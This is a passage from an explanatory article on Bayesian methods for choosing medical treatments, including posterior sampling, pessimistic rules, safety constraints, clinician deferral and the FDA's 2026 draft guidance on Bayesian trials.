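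The flat prior explains the result for greedy choice. It starts each treatment at an expected success rate of 50%, and recorded outcomes pull this estimate up towards 90%. The estimate rises more slowly for the treatment with missing outcomes, so that treatment looks worse. When both treatments succeed only 10% of the time, recorded outcomes pull the estimates down, and Chen and colleagues found that greedy choice then favours the treatment with missing data. At a success rate of 50%, missing data made hardly any difference.

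The posterior's centre shifts when outcomes are missing for reasons related to the outcomes. Patients may drop out because of side effects, or because they have died. Suppose 60 of 100 patients on a drug recover, and half of the other 40 never return for follow-up. The records show 60 recoveries and 20 failures, a recovery rate of 75%. With a thousand patients, the estimate would still be about 75%, but the posterior would be much narrower. Posterior sampling and greedy choice would both prefer this drug to one with complete follow-up and a 70% recovery rate.

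### Learning to treat sepsis from old records

Policies learned from intensive-care records can combine several of these problems. The best-known example, the AI Clinician (2018), divides patients' conditions into 752 states and their treatment into 25 options. It estimates how often each option moves a patient from one state to another, then finds the policy that would give the best expected survival if those estimates were exact. This is plug-in greedy choice applied to a whole course of treatment.

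*Offline Bayesian Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification and Posterior Value Optimisation* (Valdettaro and Faisal, 2024) replaced the fixed frequencies with a posterior and looked for the policy with the highest average survival over that posterior. In small artificial problems with known answers, this worked better than using fixed frequencies when there was little data, but the advantage mostly disappeared as data accumulated.

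With the real records, the result depended heavily on the prior. The first prior treated all 752 states as equally likely to come next. Its weight, fitted to the data, was 0.072 imaginary patients per possible next state, or about 54 for each treatment in each state. But the analysis included treatments that appeared only five times in the records.

Suppose a patient in an average state has an 80% chance of survival, and the system estimates each treatment's survival rate by adding imaginary patients who survive at that rate to the real ones. If 500 very ill patients received a treatment and 150 survived, the estimate is 35%. If five similar patients received another treatment and all died, the estimate is 73%, because the imaginary patients outnumber the real ones by more than ten to one. The 80% is invented, but Valdettaro and Faisal found a state in which the system gave a rarely tried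 treatment an unreasonably high value for this reason.

More data on the rare treatment would correct the estimate. But doctors have little reason to use the treatment again after five deaths, and a system that learns only from old records can't collect new data.

Their second prior was deliberately pessimistic and allowed only death and the next states that had occurred in the records. Under this model, the averaging policy improved survival by about 2.1% on average over the plug-in policy, and by 17.8% in one state. These figures are weak evidence that patients would benefit, because the policy was chosen to do well on the same posterior that produced them. Valdettaro and Faisal call the sensitivity to the prior a key limitation. Neither prior corrects for confounding by aspects of illness that the 752 states don't capture.

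### The time step of the data

Intensive-care staff take measurements and change treatments at irregular times. Before training a system, researchers usually average the records over fixed blocks of time, often four hours long in sepsis research. This can reverse cause and effect. Suppose a patient's blood glucose jumps at 13:10 and a doctor raises the insulin dose at 13:24. If one block runs from noon to 16:00, a common method pairs the higher dose with the average glucose from before noon and treats the jump as if it followed the dose, so insulin appears to raise blood glucose.

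In *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning*, Frost, Vaidya and Harris (2026) looked for such reversals in the records of 12,238 intensive-care patients on insulin infusions. They found that more than 70% of the glucose readings that prompted a change of dose ended up in the wrong order.

They then ran a simulated trial with 30 virtual diabetes patients, using 18 for training and six for the final test. A simulated clinician made decisions at random intervals of ten minutes to two hours, producing 10 million steps of records. They trained three learning methods on these records, either raw or processed, and then used the methods to treat the test patients.

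With four-hour blocks, all three methods did worse than the simulated clinician, and up to 60% worse than when trained on unprocessed records. A standard check on old data did not reveal the problem when it used the same blocks, because it predicted scores 1.5 to 3 times as high as the systems achieved. Its predictions were reasonably accurate when it used unprocessed records.

None of the three methods uses a posterior, so the trial can't show whether greedy choice or posterior sampling copes better. But the error is in the data, and 10 million steps didn't correct it. A posterior based on the same blocks would be centred on the same mistake. The size of the effect may differ in real hospitals, where the timing of decisions isn't random and doctors act faster when a patient gets worse. Frost and colleagues also reviewed 50 healthcare studies of this type and found that 43 put their data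 into regular time steps and 45 tested their systems only on old records.

### Normal approximations, bootstraps and ensembles

The recovery rates in the earlier examples have exact posteriors, such as Beta(2,2). Engineers can't feasibly compute an exact posterior for a neural network with millions of adjustable numbers, so they approximate it. The common approximations can all be too narrow, for different reasons.

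A normal approximation replaces the posterior with a bell curve centered on the best-fitting value. It usually works well with plenty of data but can fail badly for rare events. For treatment D, with no deaths in 20 patients, the best-fitting death rate p is zero, and the usual formula for the standard deviation, √(p(1 − p)/n), also gives zero, so every draw from the approximation is exactly zero. Posterior sampling and greedy choice would then both treat D as harmless, although the exact posterior gives a 5% chance that its death rate is above 13%.

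A bootstrap makes many copies of the dataset by drawing patients from it at random, with repeats allowed, and fits the model to each copy. The variation between the fitted models serves as the posterior. In the unlucky start described earlier, the one patient on A recovered and the one patient on B didn't. B's only patient fails to recover in every copy, so B's estimated recovery rate is always zero. Exact posterior sampling gives B to the next patient with probability 1/6, but the bootstrap version never does. The approximation of posterior sampling that Bietti and colleagues compared with greedy choice is related to the bootstrap, which may partly explain why it did poorly.

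An ensemble consists of several networks trained from different random starting points. To imitate posterior sampling, the system picks one of them at random for each patient and follows its recommendation. Even if each of ten networks were as good as an exact draw from the posterior, there would be about a 60% chance (0.95^10) that none of them recommended a treatment with a 5% chance of being best. No patient would then receive that treatment, whereas exact posterior sampling would give it to one patient in 20.

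Real ensembles can do worse, because networks trained on the same data may agree even where data are sparse. Valdettaro and Faisal used a simple navigation task with 80 possible transitions to test an ensemble method from earlier work on sepsis. By the end of training, the networks' disagreement was always small, whether they had learned from many recorded moves or only 25. All the networks had learned from the same estimated model of the task, so their disagreement didn't reflect how uncertain that model was. The uncertainty from the exact posterior shrank as data were added, as it should.

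More data improves a normal approximation. It also improves a bootstrap, as long as the system keeps trying every treatment. If the posterior is too narrow, the system may stop trying some of them.

### A posterior that collapsed too early

*An Adaptive Control Approach to Treatment Selection for Substance Use Disorders* (Pulick and Mintz, 2025) gives an example from a simulated treatment app. Each day, the app recommends either an easy task, such as reading a reminder about coping with cravings, or a demanding exercise that does more good if the patient completes it. Each completed task reduces the patient's capacity to engage, which recovers gradually, so the patient is less likely to do the next one.

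The app has to learn how quickly a patient recovers and how much each kind of task tires them. Small differences can change the best plan. In one example, the app should recommend the demanding exercise whenever the patient is fresh enough, but if the easy task were a third as tiring, it should recommend only easy tasks.

The study approximated posterior sampling. It listed possible values for three of the unknown quantities and, for each combination, kept only the best-fitting values of the rest, including the cost of the easy task. It then drew one combination at random, with better-fitting ones more likely. The method therefore ignores uncertainty about that cost within each combination.

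Pulick and Mintz simulated two patients, with 100 runs of up to 720 days for each. For the first patient, posterior sampling had the best early results of any method. For the second, who found easy tasks much less burdensome, it did worse early on than choosing tasks at random, even though the app alternated between the two kinds of task for the first ten days to gather data. An analysis after the experiment pointed to premature collapse, in which the posterior concentrates on a few explanations before the data justify it. The researchers suspect that the ignored uncertainty caused this. The candidate explanations included the true values for both patients, so a misspecified model can't be the reason.

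After about 200 days, the methods performed similarly, so more data did fix the problem here, but a real patient might have stopped using the app by then. The main alternative to posterior sampling acted on the best-fitting values but also explored at random, less and less often over time, so the study doesn't show how pure greedy choice would have performed.

### Sampling by generating missing outcomes

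Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Contextual Thompson Sampling via Generation of Missing Data*, avoid computing a posterior over a network's internal numbers. They treat uncertainty as missing data. If the system knew how every past and future patient would do on every treatment, it could simply look up which treatment was best. For each new patient, their method takes these steps:

1. Fill in all the missing outcomes at random, using a sequence model (a network trained to predict the next outcome from the earlier ones).
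2. Find the best policy for the completed data.
3. Give the patient the treatment which that policy recommends.

Treatment B, with one recovery in two patients, shows why this amounts to posterior sampling. The predicted chance that the next patient recovers is 50%. The model generates an outcome for that patient and adds it to the record, which changes the chance for the following patient to 60% after a recovery or 40% after a failure. Over thousands of generated patients, the share who recover settles at a value that differs each time the process restarts. These values follow B's exact posterior, Beta(2,2).

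The quality of the decisions then depends on the sequence model. Zhang and colleagues prove that the average regret per patient, for K treatments and T patients, is at most

√(K × H / 2T) + √(2 × excess loss)

The first term is Russo and Van Roy's bound divided by the number of patients, T, where H again measures the initial uncertainty about the best choices. This term goes to zero as T grows. The second term is a penalty for an imperfect sequence model. The excess loss measures how much worse the model predicts outcomes than the true probabilities would, added up over all treatments and patients. Zhang and colleagues note that the penalty doesn't vanish with more patients, and that some penalty of this kind is unavoidable. A system that starts with a confident but wrong prediction that a treatment is bad may never give it to anyone.

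Even small prediction errors can make the penalty large. With two equally promising treatments and 1,000 patients, the first term is 0.026. To keep the second term, the penalty, at 0.1, which would still allow 100 lost recoveries, the total excess loss over 2,000 predictions must be no more than 0.005. That is roughly the loss when every predicted chance of recovery is wrong by a tenth of a percentage point. If every prediction is wrong by five points, the penalty is above 4 and the bound is uninformative, because no patient can lose more than one recovery. The requirement is less strict for a model that makes most of its errors early and corrects them as outcomes arrive.

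The method did much better in experiments than this bound guarantees. Zhang and colleagues tested it on artificial data and simulated news recommendations, with ten options and 500 decisions per task. It had clearly lower regret than greedy choice and epsilon-greedy, even though all three used the same sequence model. This is good evidence that generating whole sequences can be a useful way to explore when the model is accurate.

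The sequence model learned from earlier tasks in which the outcome of every option was known. Hospitals don't have such data. A model can be trained on incomplete records, but if those records were confounded, the outcomes it generated would be too.

### Can a language model sample from a posterior?

*Toward Efficient Exploration by Large Language Model Agents* (2025) tested whether language models can carry out the steps of posterior sampling. One experiment had five options, each with an unknown chance of success. One model read the results so far and had to write down a plausible set of success rates, and another had to pick the option with the highest rate.

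The second model had little difficulty. The first model often gave the highest rate to the option with the most successes so far, even at a temperature of 1, so in many runs the system explored little more than a greedy system would. Temperature also had a large effect on performance, which is another reason not to treat a model's repeated answers as a posterior.

The experiment tested models from early 2025 on a simple betting problem. Newer models might do better, and treatment decisions could give different results. A hospital could check a particular model by asking it many times for a plausible recovery rate. With a flat prior, the answers should have a standard deviation of about 22 percentage points after one recovery in two patients, and about 5 points after 51 recoveries in 102 patients. If the answers vary equally in both cases, they don't reflect how much evidence there is.

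## What protects patients when the posterior may be wrong?

Greedy choice and posterior sampling both take the posterior as given, so protection against a wrong one has to come from other safeguards. Some limit which treatments the system may choose, while others test the model against outside evidence or pass the decision to a clinician. Several of these safeguards themselves depend on the posterior whose errors they are meant to guard against.

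### Limiting the choice to accepted treatments

The simplest safeguard is to have clinicians list the acceptable treatments for each kind of patient and let the system choose only from that list. However wrong the posterior is, no patient gets a treatment that clinicians have ruled out, and the most a patient can lose is the difference between the best and worst treatments on the list. Drawing up the list also provides the check on clinical opinion that London's defence of randomisation depends on. But clinical opinion can be wrong, so the list may leave out a better treatment that nobody uses yet or include one whose harm nobody has noticed.

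In *Clinician-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, Tang, Modi and colleagues (2020) instead build the list from training records, allowing a sepsis treatment only if it occurs there at least five times for patients in a similar condition. This is a low threshold, because five cases provide little evidence about whether a treatment works.

A plan can also go wrong when every step is common. A series of ordinary doses may bring a patient into a condition that rarely occurs in the records, where the model's predictions are mostly guesses. *Offline Guarded Safe Reinforcement Learning for Medical Treatment Optimization Strategies* (Yan, Shen and colleagues, 2025) therefore draws a boundary around the recorded combinations of condition and treatment, and rejects plans that are likely to leave it. It adds separate limits on physiological harm, because the records may contain unsafe treatments.

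Their guarantee is that the patient stays inside the boundary with high probability for a set number of steps. It requires a minimum number of records, and the stated minimum looks too low. If the two error tolerances in the formula differ by one percentage point, the formula requires only 16 records for 99% confidence, whereas Hoeffding's inequality, the standard one for averages, would require about 23,000. Staying inside the boundary also does not correct for confounding. On sepsis records, Yan and colleagues report a 78% reduction in estimated mortality compared with clinicians' decisions. Nobody has treated patients this way, and a reduction that large could easily reflect confounding or errors in the model.

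### Choosing among near-equals

Another safeguard allows variation only where it should cost little. The system of Tang and colleagues returns a set of treatments for each patient instead of a single one. The sets must satisfy

value under the worst choices the sets allow ≥ (1 − ζ) × best achievable value

where ζ is a margin such as 5%. They prefer a percentage to a fixed number of points because a fixed margin hits the sickest patients hardest. Losing five points is a small part of a 90% chance of survival but a quarter of a 20% chance.

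For a single decision with flat priors, treatment B's expected recovery rate of 0.500 is 84% of A's, so a 5% margin excludes B. With the Beta(6,4) prior, B's rate is 97% of A's, so B is in the near-equal set. The guarantee therefore depends on the centre of the posterior, and a different prior can change which treatments count as near-equal.

Small losses can compound over several decisions in a row. Sepsis records that cover 72 hours in four-hour blocks contain 18 decisions. If each decision is allowed to give up 5% of the patient's remaining chance of survival, the patient could be left with as little as 0.95^18, or 40%, of the original chance. Tang and colleagues avoid this by counting the losses that later choices could add. But their proof requires the true value of the best policy, which a hospital would have to estimate. It also assumes that patients never return to an earlier condition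 and that no outcome scores below zero. Their own sepsis application, which covers 20,940 patients, scores a death as −100, so the proof doesn't apply to it.

In this design, the clinician or the patient picks from the set. Tang and colleagues scored treatments by survival, but two doses with similar survival can have very different side effects, which a person can take into account. A hospital could instead randomise within the set. If the posterior is right, this would lose at most 5% of the expected benefit, and it would produce randomised records, which greedy choice does not. But it would not use the clinician's knowledge of whatever the score leaves out.

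### A budget for exploration

Conservative bandits protect the total result over all patients. The designers set a floor, such as 90% of the recoveries expected under standard care, and the system must stay above it at all times. For each patient, an exploring algorithm, such as posterior sampling, proposes a treatment. The system then calculates a low estimate of total recoveries to date if this patient receives it. If the estimate is above the floor, the patient gets the proposed treatment, and otherwise they get standard care.

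Suppose standard care is known to cure 60% of patients, so the floor is 0.54 recoveries per patient. Each patient on standard care adds 0.06 to the budget. A patient on a new, untested treatment might have no chance of recovery, which would take 0.54 from it. The system must therefore treat nine patients with standard care for each one who gets the new treatment, until results justify raising the low estimate of the new treatment's cure rate.

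Ordinary confidence intervals can supply the low estimates, so this guarantee needn't rely on a prior or a posterior. It does assume that recovery rates are stable and that the system records every outcome that matters. The guarantee also protects only the total number of recoveries. After 1,000 patients on standard care, the budget is 60 recoveries, enough to give the next 111 patients a treatment that cures nobody. A real system would detect the failures long before then, but the floor alone wouldn't stop the treatment. Restarting the count periodically would limit how much budget can build up.

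### Ranking treatments by a low estimate

A pessimistic rule scores each treatment by a low but plausible estimate of its benefit and picks the treatment with the highest score. In the simplest version, that estimate is the 5th percentile of the posterior.

Suppose treatment A has had 60 recoveries in 100 patients, and drug E has cured both of its first two patients. With flat priors, the posteriors are Beta(61,41) for A and Beta(3,1) for E. The last two columns give the expected recoveries among 100 patients who arrive before any new results, if A really cures 60%.

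| Rule | Value for A | Value for E | Patients given E | Recoveries if E cures 75% | Recoveries if E cures 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy choice | 0.60 (mean) | 0.75 (mean) | 100 | 75 | 40 |
| Posterior sampling | a random draw | a random draw | 78 | 72 | 44 |
| Pessimistic rule | 0.52 (5th percentile) | 0.37 (5th percentile) | 0 | 60 | 60 |

The pessimistic rule gives up the most if E is good but loses nothing if E is bad. How pessimistic the rule should be is a separate decision. At the 25th percentile, E's estimate is 0.63 and A's is 0.57, so the rule would pick E.

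Pessimism is most useful when the system learns only from old records that contain many rarely used treatments. Suppose the records include 20 drugs that each cure 40% of patients, with two patients on each drug. The chance that at least one drug cured both its patients is 97%. Greedy choice would then pick that drug over A, and without new data nothing would correct the mistake, whereas the pessimistic rule would still pick A.

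The same caution is a drawback when a system learns from its own patients. Four recoveries in four patients would raise E's low estimate to 0.55, above A's, but under the pessimistic rule nobody gets E, so the system never collects those results. The rule can therefore keep choosing A indefinitely, even where greedy choice would have tried the new drug.

Zhou, Qi and colleagues (2022), in *Optimizing Pessimism in Dynamic Treatment Regimes*, combine pessimism with ideas from Thompson sampling for courses of treatment learned from records. For a single decision, the method works as follows:

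1. Fit a Bayesian model to the records.
2. Find a region that contains 90% or 95% of the posterior probability for the model's parameters.
3. Draw many parameter sets from the posterior and discard those outside the region.
4. For each treatment, keep the lowest expected benefit that any remaining draw gives.
5. Recommend the treatment for which this figure is highest.

For a series of decisions, Zhou and colleagues start with the last one and work backwards, using the low estimate for each stage as the target for the stage before. They use the posterior draws only to find the low estimates, so the final choice isn't random. They say that randomising treatments contradicts pessimism when the system can't collect new data.

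Zhou and colleagues prove that with pessimism, the average regret depends on how precisely the records determine the benefit of the best treatment. Without pessimism, a poor estimate for any treatment can make the system choose badly, as with the 20 drugs. The proof assumes that one of the candidate models is true and that there are many records. The paper leaves misspecified models to future work. If confounding makes a good drug look bad, its pessimistic estimate will also be too low.

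In their simulations, pessimism reduced regret when the records contained few examples of the inferior treatments. When the records covered all treatments well, their method did about as well as the ordinary one, while an earlier pessimistic method penalised uncertainty too heavily. The earlier method's results depended strongly on how its degree of pessimism was set. On intensive-care records, the new method scored highest of the three, but this score is again an estimate from old data.

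### Requiring safety under many draws

Pessimism about benefit doesn't limit harm. Suppose a hospital accepts a death rate of at most 1%, and 99 patients have taken treatment D without a death. With a flat prior, D's mean death rate is 0.99%, so D is acceptable if the limit applies to the mean. But there is still a 37% probability that its true death rate is above 1%.

A stricter test draws many death rates from the posterior and allows D only if all are within the limit. With 20 draws, D would pass about once in 10,000 attempts. To give it an 82% chance of passing, the hospital would need about 458 patients without a death. More draws make the test stricter, so choosing the number of draws is a safety decision.

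*Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to machines that learn while operating. Its method draws a set of possible models and requires each new policy to keep expected harm below the limit under all of them, with a margin for error. The paper proves that, with high probability, every policy used during learning then stays within the true limit. The system acts greedily unless its greedy policy would teach it too little, which is similar to Greedy-First.

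The proof assumes that the truth lies within a known distance of the starting model and that at least one policy is safe under every model within that distance. Vignola and colleagues state that nobody can certify any policy as safe without such assumptions. They draw the models from the prior and then trim them to fit the data, so an overconfident prior could invalidate the guarantee from the start. The limit also applies only to expected harm. The tests involved simulated pendulums and carts and a remote-controlled car. In both simulated tasks, a version that applied the limit only to the average model exceeded it.

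A patient can also deteriorate past a medical limit between two checks. *Interaction-Limited Safe Continuous-Time RL for Dynamical Medical Treatment* (Wang, Kawano and colleagues, 2026) sets stricter limits at each check so that the patient is likely to stay within the real limit until the next one.

### When the model omits a harm

None of these calculations protects patients from a harm that the model leaves out. Suppose E causes the delayed liver damage from the earlier example, which kills 5% of patients. When E's record covers two patients, the pessimistic rule happens to avoid E. Then suppose a trial elsewhere brings that record to 75 recoveries in 100. E's low estimate is now 0.67, well above A's, and the probability that E has the higher recovery rate is about 99%.

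Greedy choice and the pessimistic rule then give E to everyone, causing five deaths per 100 patients, and posterior sampling causes 4.9. Requiring safety under many draws changes nothing, because every draw comes from a model that omits liver damage. A conservative bandit would record more than enough recoveries to meet its safety constraint. A list of accepted treatments would help only if a clinician suspected the harm and removed E.

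### Checks from outside the model

A calibration check compares the model's predictions with what happens to new patients. If the system gave 200 patients a 75% chance of recovery and only 130 (65%) recovered, chance alone would produce a gap that large less than 1% of the time. Even if the averages matched, the posterior could have the wrong width. To test the width, a hospital would need results for many treatments or sites, so that it could check whether about 95% of the model's 95% intervals contain the recovery rates found later.

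Calibration checks test only the predictions for treatments that patients receive. A system that always chooses A can predict A's results perfectly while being badly wrong about B. Posterior sampling gives B to some patients, which provides some data for checking the predictions about B. Checking calibration on recovery would also miss E's liver damage, because the recovery predictions are right.

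A posterior predictive check tests whether the model could plausibly have produced the data it learned from. Antibiotic A cured 40 of its first 50 patients but only 20 of the next 50. To check a model that assumes a fixed recovery rate, one simulates many sets of 100 patients from its posterior and compares the two halves of each set. The halves differ by 20 or more recoveries in fewer than one set in 10,000, so the assumption of a fixed rate is almost certainly wrong. Comparing only the total number of recoveries would miss the change, because the model has already been fitted to that total, so someone has to think of comparing earlier patients with later ones.

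The prior needs a similar check. Sokolova and colleagues point out that giving each of two treatments a flat prior implies a difference between them with a standard deviation of about 41 percentage points, while drugs that reach late-stage trials typically improve outcomes by only a few points.

Simulation can also show what a rule would do if the model were wrong. The team creates patients under one set of assumptions and has the system analyse them under another. For example, the simulated E could kill 5% of patients without the system recording the deaths, and the team would count them under each rule. Zhao recommends varying the definition of the outcome, the strength of unmeasured confounding and the mix of patients, and reporting the conditions under which a policy stops being acceptable. He warns that a mathematical worst case gives false comfort if it excludes the change that occurs.

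Stopping rules limit harm once patients are at risk. But a rule based on the posterior, such as stopping when one treatment has a 99% chance of being better, carries over any error in it. Sokolova and colleagues write that a Bayesian posterior needs no correction for repeated looks at the data, but that confirmatory trials still need thresholds fixed in advance and simulations of how often those thresholds lead to mistakes.

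A hospital can count all deaths without using the model. Suppose it pauses E if at least three of the first 100 patients die within a year, from any cause. If 5% die, the hospital has an 88% chance of pausing E. If E is harmless and only 0.5% die from other causes, the chance is 1.4%. But if deaths take six months to appear and 50 new patients start E each month, another 300 patients will have taken it by then, and at a 5% death rate about 15 of them will die.

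Trials often protect patients with an independent monitoring committee, which reviews the results and can recommend stopping. Its members can react to an unexpected pattern, such as several cases of liver failure, before the results reach any formal threshold. They can do so only if somebody follows patients for long enough and reports harms that aren't included in the outcome the system optimises.

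### Deferring to a clinician

A system can also decline to recommend a treatment. Zhao argues that uncertainty should determine whether it recommends, defers, collects more information, narrows the options or escalates the case to a person. A system that sometimes abstains makes recommendations for fewer patients but may be more useful than one that always answers.

Suppose the system defers whenever the model gives another treatment more than a 10% chance of being better. It would defer on A and B, where that chance is 36%. It wouldn't defer on the confounded drug F, because the model gave F almost no chance of being better. Deferral based on the posterior can therefore catch uncertain choices, but it misses errors to which the model assigns high probability. A hospital can add triggers that don't use the posterior, such as deferring for every patient under 18 or every irreversible operation.

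Even after a handover, clinicians may not catch the error. Zhao describes automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's advice too readily, and alert fatigue, in which people stop responding to frequent warnings. Both can cause harm even if the model is accurate when tested alone. If a system makes a harmful recommendation to 5% of patients and clinicians stop 60% of them, 2% of patients are still harmed. Explaining the recommendations may not help clinicians stop more of them because, as Zhao notes, an explanation can sound plausible without reflecting how the model reached its answer.

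The treatment patients receive therefore depends on both the system and the clinician, and Zhao wants studies to test the two together. These studies should record how the recommendation appeared, how quickly the clinician responded and when they overrode it. Overrides also affect later data. If clinicians mostly override the system for the sickest patients, those patients' outcomes can confound the next version of the model.

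Before launch, a hospital can run a silent trial, in which clinicians don't see the system's recommendations. This can reveal odd recommendations and poor predictions for the treatments doctors chose. It can't show how patients would have done on the treatments the system recommended, or how doctors would respond to its recommendations. After launch, Zhao recommends monitoring treatments, outcomes, overrides and data quality, and being ready to withdraw the system if any of these change. His paper is a review without new data, so it doesn't measure how well these steps protect patients.

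### What the FDA's draft guidance asks for

The FDA's January 2026 draft guidance on Bayesian methods is nonbinding and mainly covers how drug trials reach their primary conclusions, not how a clinical AI chooses treatments. But it shows what a regulator wants to know before relying on a posterior.

First, the trial team should say in advance what would count as success. The usual form is

P(d > a) > c

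where d is the size of the treatment effect, a is the smallest effect that counts as a benefit, and c is the required probability. Take E after 75 recoveries in 100, compared with A. The probability that E is better at all is about 99%, so E passes with a = 0 and c = 0.975. If E's known risks mean that it must cure at least five more patients in 100 to be worthwhile, the probability is only about 93%, and E fails.

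The team can choose c in several ways. For some adaptive designs, it can use simulations to find a value that keeps the false positive rate at a conventional level, typically 2.5%. If the prior accurately summarises earlier evidence, the team and the agency can decide directly how much remaining doubt is acceptable. The draft also allows criteria that weigh the losses from approving a useless drug against those from rejecting a good one, and such criteria can take safety into account.

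Second, sponsors should specify and justify the prior before the trial. If it borrows from earlier studies, they need a stronger justification, including why those studies are relevant. The draft warns that even a supposedly uninformative prior can strongly affect the result when the data contain little information about a quantity, as happened with D's death rate. Where similar drugs have repeatedly failed, it suggests sceptical priors, which give little weight to very large benefits. In adaptive trials, these can also counteract lucky or unlucky early results.

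Third, the team should test the design under assumptions that differ from its own. The draft distinguishes the analysis prior, which the trial will use, from design priors, which generate the simulated truths, and says that design priors should include pessimistic ones. Suppose a trial detects 90% of effective drugs and wrongly passes 2.5% of useless ones. If 20% of candidate drugs work, 90% of the drugs that pass are effective. If only 5% work, 65% of those that pass are effective. The draft also says that simulations should cover conflict between the prior and the data, including the case where the drug has no effect. Results depend most on the analysis prior when the trial is small or the team looks at the data early, which is also when a system that adapts from the first patient makes its riskiest choices.

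The draft treats safety and tolerability as objectives that require data collection, alongside the main success criterion. For E, those would be the only trial data that could reveal the liver damage, because E's recovery results pass the test.
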